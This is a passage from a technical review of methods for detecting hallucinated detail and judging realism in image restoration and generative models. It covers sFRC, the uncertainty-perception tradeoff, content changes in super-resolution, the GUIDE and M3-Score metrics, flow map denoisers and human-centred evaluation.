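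Other tests look for false detail directly. *sFRC for assessing hallucinations in medical image restoration* (2026) compares small patches of a reconstruction with the reference, one band of spatial frequencies at a time, and flags patches that stop matching it at too coarse a scale. The researchers tuned the cut-off for flagging on known errors, such as false plaques and indentations in CT. In MRI, they tuned it on errors in the folds of the brain, and the method also caught the removal of a dark signal. The method needs a reference image, so it can help choose a model but can't check a new patient's scan.

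### The uncertainty-perception tradeoff

Cohen, Kligvasser and colleagues (2024), in *Looks Too Good To Be True*, proved that perfect realism at least doubles a certain measure of uncertainty. They used entropy power, which describes how widely a random quantity spreads. For an error *E* across *d* pixels, with entropy *h*(*E*), it is:

$$N(E) = \frac{1}{2\pi e}\,e^{2h(E)/d}$$

The inherent uncertainty of a reconstruction problem is *N*(*X*|*Y*), the entropy power of the true image *X* given the measurement *Y*. For a single normally distributed number, the entropy power *N* equals the variance.

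Perfect realism here means that every output is a posterior sample. The doubling follows from the entropy power inequality, a standard result about independent random quantities: the entropy power of their difference is at least the sum of their entropy powers. For a given measurement, the truth and the output are independent and have the same distribution, so:

$$N(\hat{X}-X\,|\,Y)\;\ge\; N(\hat{X}\,|\,Y)+N(X\,|\,Y) = 2N(X\,|\,Y)$$

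In the earlier example of a single number measured with noise, the inherent uncertainty is 0.5 and the error of a posterior sample has an entropy power of 1.0. For Gaussian (bell-shaped) distributions, the error's entropy power is always exactly twice the inherent uncertainty.

For less realistic models, the minimum uncertainty is at least the inherent uncertainty multiplied by a factor $\eta$ between 1 and 2, and it equals that product for bell-shaped distributions. If *P* is the Rényi divergence, a measure of how far the outputs are from the true distribution, then:

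$$\eta(P) = 2e^{2P/d}-\sqrt{\left(2e^{2P/d}-1\right)^2-1}$$

Cohen and colleagues conclude that the tradeoff is more severe for larger images. With *P* = 0.1, the factor is 1.40 for one pixel and 1.91 for 100 pixels. But part of this increase comes from holding the total divergence fixed, since a divergence of 0.1 spread over 100 pixels is a much closer match per pixel. If 100 independent pixels each had a divergence of 0.1, the total would be 10 and the factor would again be 1.40.

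Entropy power is also an imperfect measure of hallucination. In the roof example, only two images are possible, and any distribution over a few separate images has an entropy power of zero. The doubling in the theorem therefore still gives zero, even though a sample puts the roof on the wrong side half the time.

Cohen and colleagues also compared real models on enlarging photographs by a factor of four and on filling in missing areas. No model combined low uncertainty with high realism, and among the best ones a small gain in realism came with a large rise in uncertainty. These results agree with the theorem but do not test it closely, because the researchers had to replace entropy power with an upper bound and measured realism with networks that score an image's appearance without using the measurement.

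The result applies to a single output. A user who views many samples can see which details vary between them, and so which parts of the image the measurement leaves uncertain.

### When super-resolution changes the content

Rocafort, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating and Preserving High-level Fidelity in Super-Resolution*, asked people whether enlarged photographs still showed the same things as the originals. At least 12 people answered yes or no for each of 723 images, which came from two GANs and three diffusion models. Most images got nearly unanimous answers, so the changes were usually either obvious or negligible.

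SeeSR, a diffusion model that had scored well for visual quality in earlier studies, often changed the content of images. It turned a bride into a rock and a rubber duck into a parrot. The researchers blame the caption that SeeSR writes for the low-resolution picture and uses to guide the enlargement, because a wrong caption leads to the wrong object. StableSR, an older diffusion model with less attractive output, mostly kept the content. The two GANs also changed it often, because their output was too vague to recognise. Generative models therefore differ in how much they hallucinate, and a developer can choose between them on this basis.

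The Spearman correlation with people's judgments was 0.45 for PSNR, 0.54 for SSIM and 0.77 for LPIPS. It was 0.81 for VIF, a 2006 metric that estimates how much of the reference's information survives, and 0.84 for an image-recognition network fine-tuned on the judgments. The test set had only about 145 images, too few to separate the network reliably from VIF, but PSNR and SSIM were clearly worse. Even their correlations may be too high, because the researchers selected images to cover the full range from faithful to badly altered, which tends to raise correlations.

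The researchers then retrained SeeSR with an added penalty for changing the content. The best version raised PSNR from 20.75 to 21.08 dB and lowered the estimated change in content from 0.434 to 0.412, on a scale from 0 to 1. The gains are small, and the estimate came from another network trained on the same human judgments. They did not ask people to judge the retrained model's output.

### GUIDE

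*Beyond Realism* (Simionescu and Costa, 2026) proposes a protocol called GUIDE for datasets of generated images meant for training other networks. GUIDE does not compare each output with its own reference, so it can't replace the tests above for reconstructions.

Two of its scores come from training a classifier on different data and testing it on real data. Let $a_r$ be its score after training on real data, $a_g$ on generated data only, $a_{rg}$ on both together, and $a_{rr}$ on the real data plus an equally large second set of real data. Then:

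$$\text{Quality} = \frac{a_g}{a_r}, \qquad \text{Utility} = \frac{a_{rg}-a_r}{a_{rr}-a_r}$$

Both scores are limited to between 0 and 1. If the classifier scores 0.80 when trained on real data, 0.76 on generated data, 0.81 on both and 0.84 on real data plus extra real data, Quality is 0.95 and Utility is 0.25. The generated images are nearly as good as real ones for training from scratch, but adding them to the real data improves the classifier's score only a quarter as much as adding more real images would.

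As Simionescu and Costa replaced more of the generated data with copies of the training data, the resulting set mixed better with the real data, but its Utility fell. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, the GAN StyleGAN2-lite ranked third on FID but had a Utility of zero, while the model ranked fourth had the highest Quality and Utility. On handwritten digits, however, StyleGAN2-lite was among the best for Utility, so the CIFAR-10 result does not carry over to every dataset.

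The choice of classifier can also affect whether a model passes. GUIDE also deducts an allowance for statistical uncertainty from each score, then compares the result with a pass mark. In controlled tests, about half of the runs failed the Utility mark with logistic regression, and none failed with a nearest-neighbour classifier. Simionescu and Costa also acknowledge that their rankings do not account for the variation from retraining a generator.

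### M3-Score

Another approach is to report several properties separately instead of combining them into one number like FID. *M3-Score* (Nishankar, Sanjeewani and Perera, 2026) does this for generated CT and MRI images, using features from a network trained on medical scans. Fidelity is the distance between the real and generated sets. Coverage is the share of real images that have a generated image nearby. Memorization is the share of generated images that lie closer to a real image than real images typically lie to each other.

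The researchers compared several sets of images with 500 real brain scans from different patients:

| Images | Fidelity distance (0 is best) | Coverage | Memorization |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real scans of other patients | 0 | 0.970 | 0.478 |
| Diffusion model | 0.073 | 0.384 | 0.010 |
| Same model, half replaced by near-copies of real scans | 0.017 | 0.982 | 0.506 |
| Weaker diffusion model | 0.216 | 0.002 | 0 |

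The first diffusion model's images looked plausible but covered only 38% of the real scans. FID alone would not have distinguished the model's fidelity from its poor coverage. Replacing half of its images with near-copies of training scans improved both fidelity and coverage, and only the memorization score detected the copying.

Real scans provide a baseline for memorization rates. The rate for two sets of real scans is normally about 0.5, so a rate of 0.478 doesn't indicate widespread copying. The diffusion model's rate of 0.010 is ambiguous, because it rules out copying but also suggests that few of its images are as close to real scans as other patients' scans are.

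Like FID, M3-Score can't measure whether a reconstruction matches a particular patient. Nishankar and colleagues intend it to complement FID and SSIM, and limit its use to types of scan similar to those its network was trained on.

### Flow map denoisers

A developer may not have to choose between a low-error model and a realistic one. *Flow Map Denoisers* describes a single trained model with a setting, called the lookahead, that moves its output from the posterior mean towards a realistic image. The researchers prove that each setting gives the lowest possible MSE for its level of realism when the data follow a bell curve with the same spread in every direction. In the single-number example, changing the setting would raise the multiplier from 0.5 to 0.707.

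For photographs there is no such proof. These are the results for human and animal faces when 90% of the pixels were missing or motion had blurred the image:

| Images and damage | PSNR in dB, low-error setting | PSNR in dB, realistic setting | FID, low-error setting | FID, realistic setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human faces, missing pixels | **27.29** | 26.03 | 48.88 | **46.79** |
| Human faces, motion blur | **29.79** | 29.42 | 53.65 | **52.61** |
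| Animal faces, missing pixels | **24.99** | 23.23 | 13.49 | **9.11** |
| Animal faces, motion blur | **25.40** | 23.31 | 20.37 | **14.04** |

The setting had the intended effect in all four cases but lowered PSNR by 0.4 to 2.1 dB. The FID gains for human faces are too small to rely on, especially since the results seem to come from only 100 images per test. Nishankar and colleagues found that FID changed by a factor of 2.5 across a twentyfold range of sample sizes.

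Training took about ten days on eight GPUs, compared with four days for a standard flow model. When the missing pixels formed one large block, realism did not improve steadily with the setting. The method is designed to produce realistic statistics over many images, not correct probabilities in each case, so it would not give the flood-threatened town the probability it needs. The researcher still has to choose a setting, but can now do so by running the downstream test at several settings of the same model.

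### Human-centred evaluation

For photographs that people will only look at, human preference is the downstream score. In *Evaluation of Visual Processing Should Be Human-Centered, Not Metric-Centered*, Hu, Yu and colleagues (2026) examined 26 image restoration models published since 2014. Of these, 25 were evaluated with PSNR, but only five had a study with human viewers. The researchers accept that human ratings are expensive and inconsistent, and would keep metrics for training and rapid comparison, but they object to treating a higher score as the goal of research.

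Newer metrics that rate an image without a reference do not solve the problem. Hu and colleagues raised these scores with ordinary image sharpening, and over-sharpened images often scored higher even though they looked unnatural.

The model people prefer overall can be the wrong choice for a particular kind of image. In one comparison, people judged the diffusion model SUPIR at least as good as the regression model HAT 83.5% of the time overall. For hand-drawn pictures, however, they judged HAT at least as good as SUPIR 77.7% of the time, probably because SUPIR distorted the drawing style. HAT would therefore be the better choice for restoring old comics, despite the overall result.

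Hu and colleagues do not extend their argument to medical imaging or remote sensing, which they say need separate and more cautious criteria. Ordinary photographs may also call for caution, since Rocafort and colleagues found that SeeSR's attractive images often showed the wrong thing. Researchers can ask viewers which image looks better and, separately, whether each one still shows what the original did.
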